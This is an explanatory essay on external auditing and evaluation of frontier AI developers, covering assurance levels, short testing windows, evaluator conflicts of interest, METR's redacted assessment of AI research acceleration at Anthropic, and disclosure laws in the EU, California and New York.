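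Naam uses records of real work to question benchmark forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, and argues that the tasks models can handle in practice are much shorter than people have predicted from METR's trend. He also reports that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those predictions implied.

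The data come from the right domain for a claim about research at those companies. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. A fair comparison needs a fixed set of tasks, or at least a measure of how the mix changed. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data, so his evidence doesn't cover every leading developer.

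### Levels of assurance

An outsider who sees a company's internal records could examine more of these questions. In Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the answer is a system of independent audits with four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
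| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements on trust | Not yet feasible |
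| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. A company could then no longer cite an audit of an old model or of safeguards it had since changed. The proposal has many and varied contributors, but several work for evaluation organisations, which would probably gain work from more audits.

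The work evaluators describe falls far short of the higher levels. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. METR's time-horizon test usually takes at least one to two weeks, so one technical fault could use up the entire window.

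Short testing windows limit how many conditions testers can cover, because those who run out of time drop languages, tools or repeat runs. According to Axios, testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on use, which limits coverage too. Harder tests can also be expensive. One evaluation company considered building a cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws and found that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

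Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It has disclosed that this encourages a cordial relationship, and that some of its staff have close friends or other personal ties at AI companies. Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators are to have employee-like access at Anthropic, already had a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's products. Readers need to know about these ties, even though they don't prove that any finding is wrong.

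Outside tests can also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that they should begin during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it happened before the public could have learned of the danger from a pre-release report.

### Deep access and redacted evidence

More access would help with many of these problems, but access alone does not give readers evidence, a distinction that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Readers learn only from what an evaluator can finish, interpret and publish.

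METR's recent work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey. The survey was part of the private evidence that, METR notes, the report relied on but only summarised, so an ordinary reader would have had much less evidence to judge by.

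From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, staff had guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

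Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A notice in the report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies, says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

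A reader can check the remaining evidence, but it may not be the evidence that persuaded METR. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. One model in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord reads the public scores as progress about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the only part of the analysis Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Both could be right, but outsiders can't determine that from the public scores alone.

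In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which it planned stronger security measures. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. METR's estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so even full publication would leave a claim about all AI research partly untested.

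METR negotiated the right to tell readers when redactions mattered to its findings. That doesn't replace the missing evidence, but it lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. OpenAI reviewed METR's June report, and the review led to no changes in the conclusions. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

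### Duties to disclose and promises to audit

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents to regulators. NPR reports that the EU recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a developer can meet this requirement by disclosing that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

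The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on audits but is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could meet that pledge at any of the four assurance levels, so one that announces an audit should also say how long the auditors had, which records they saw and who could remove material from their report.
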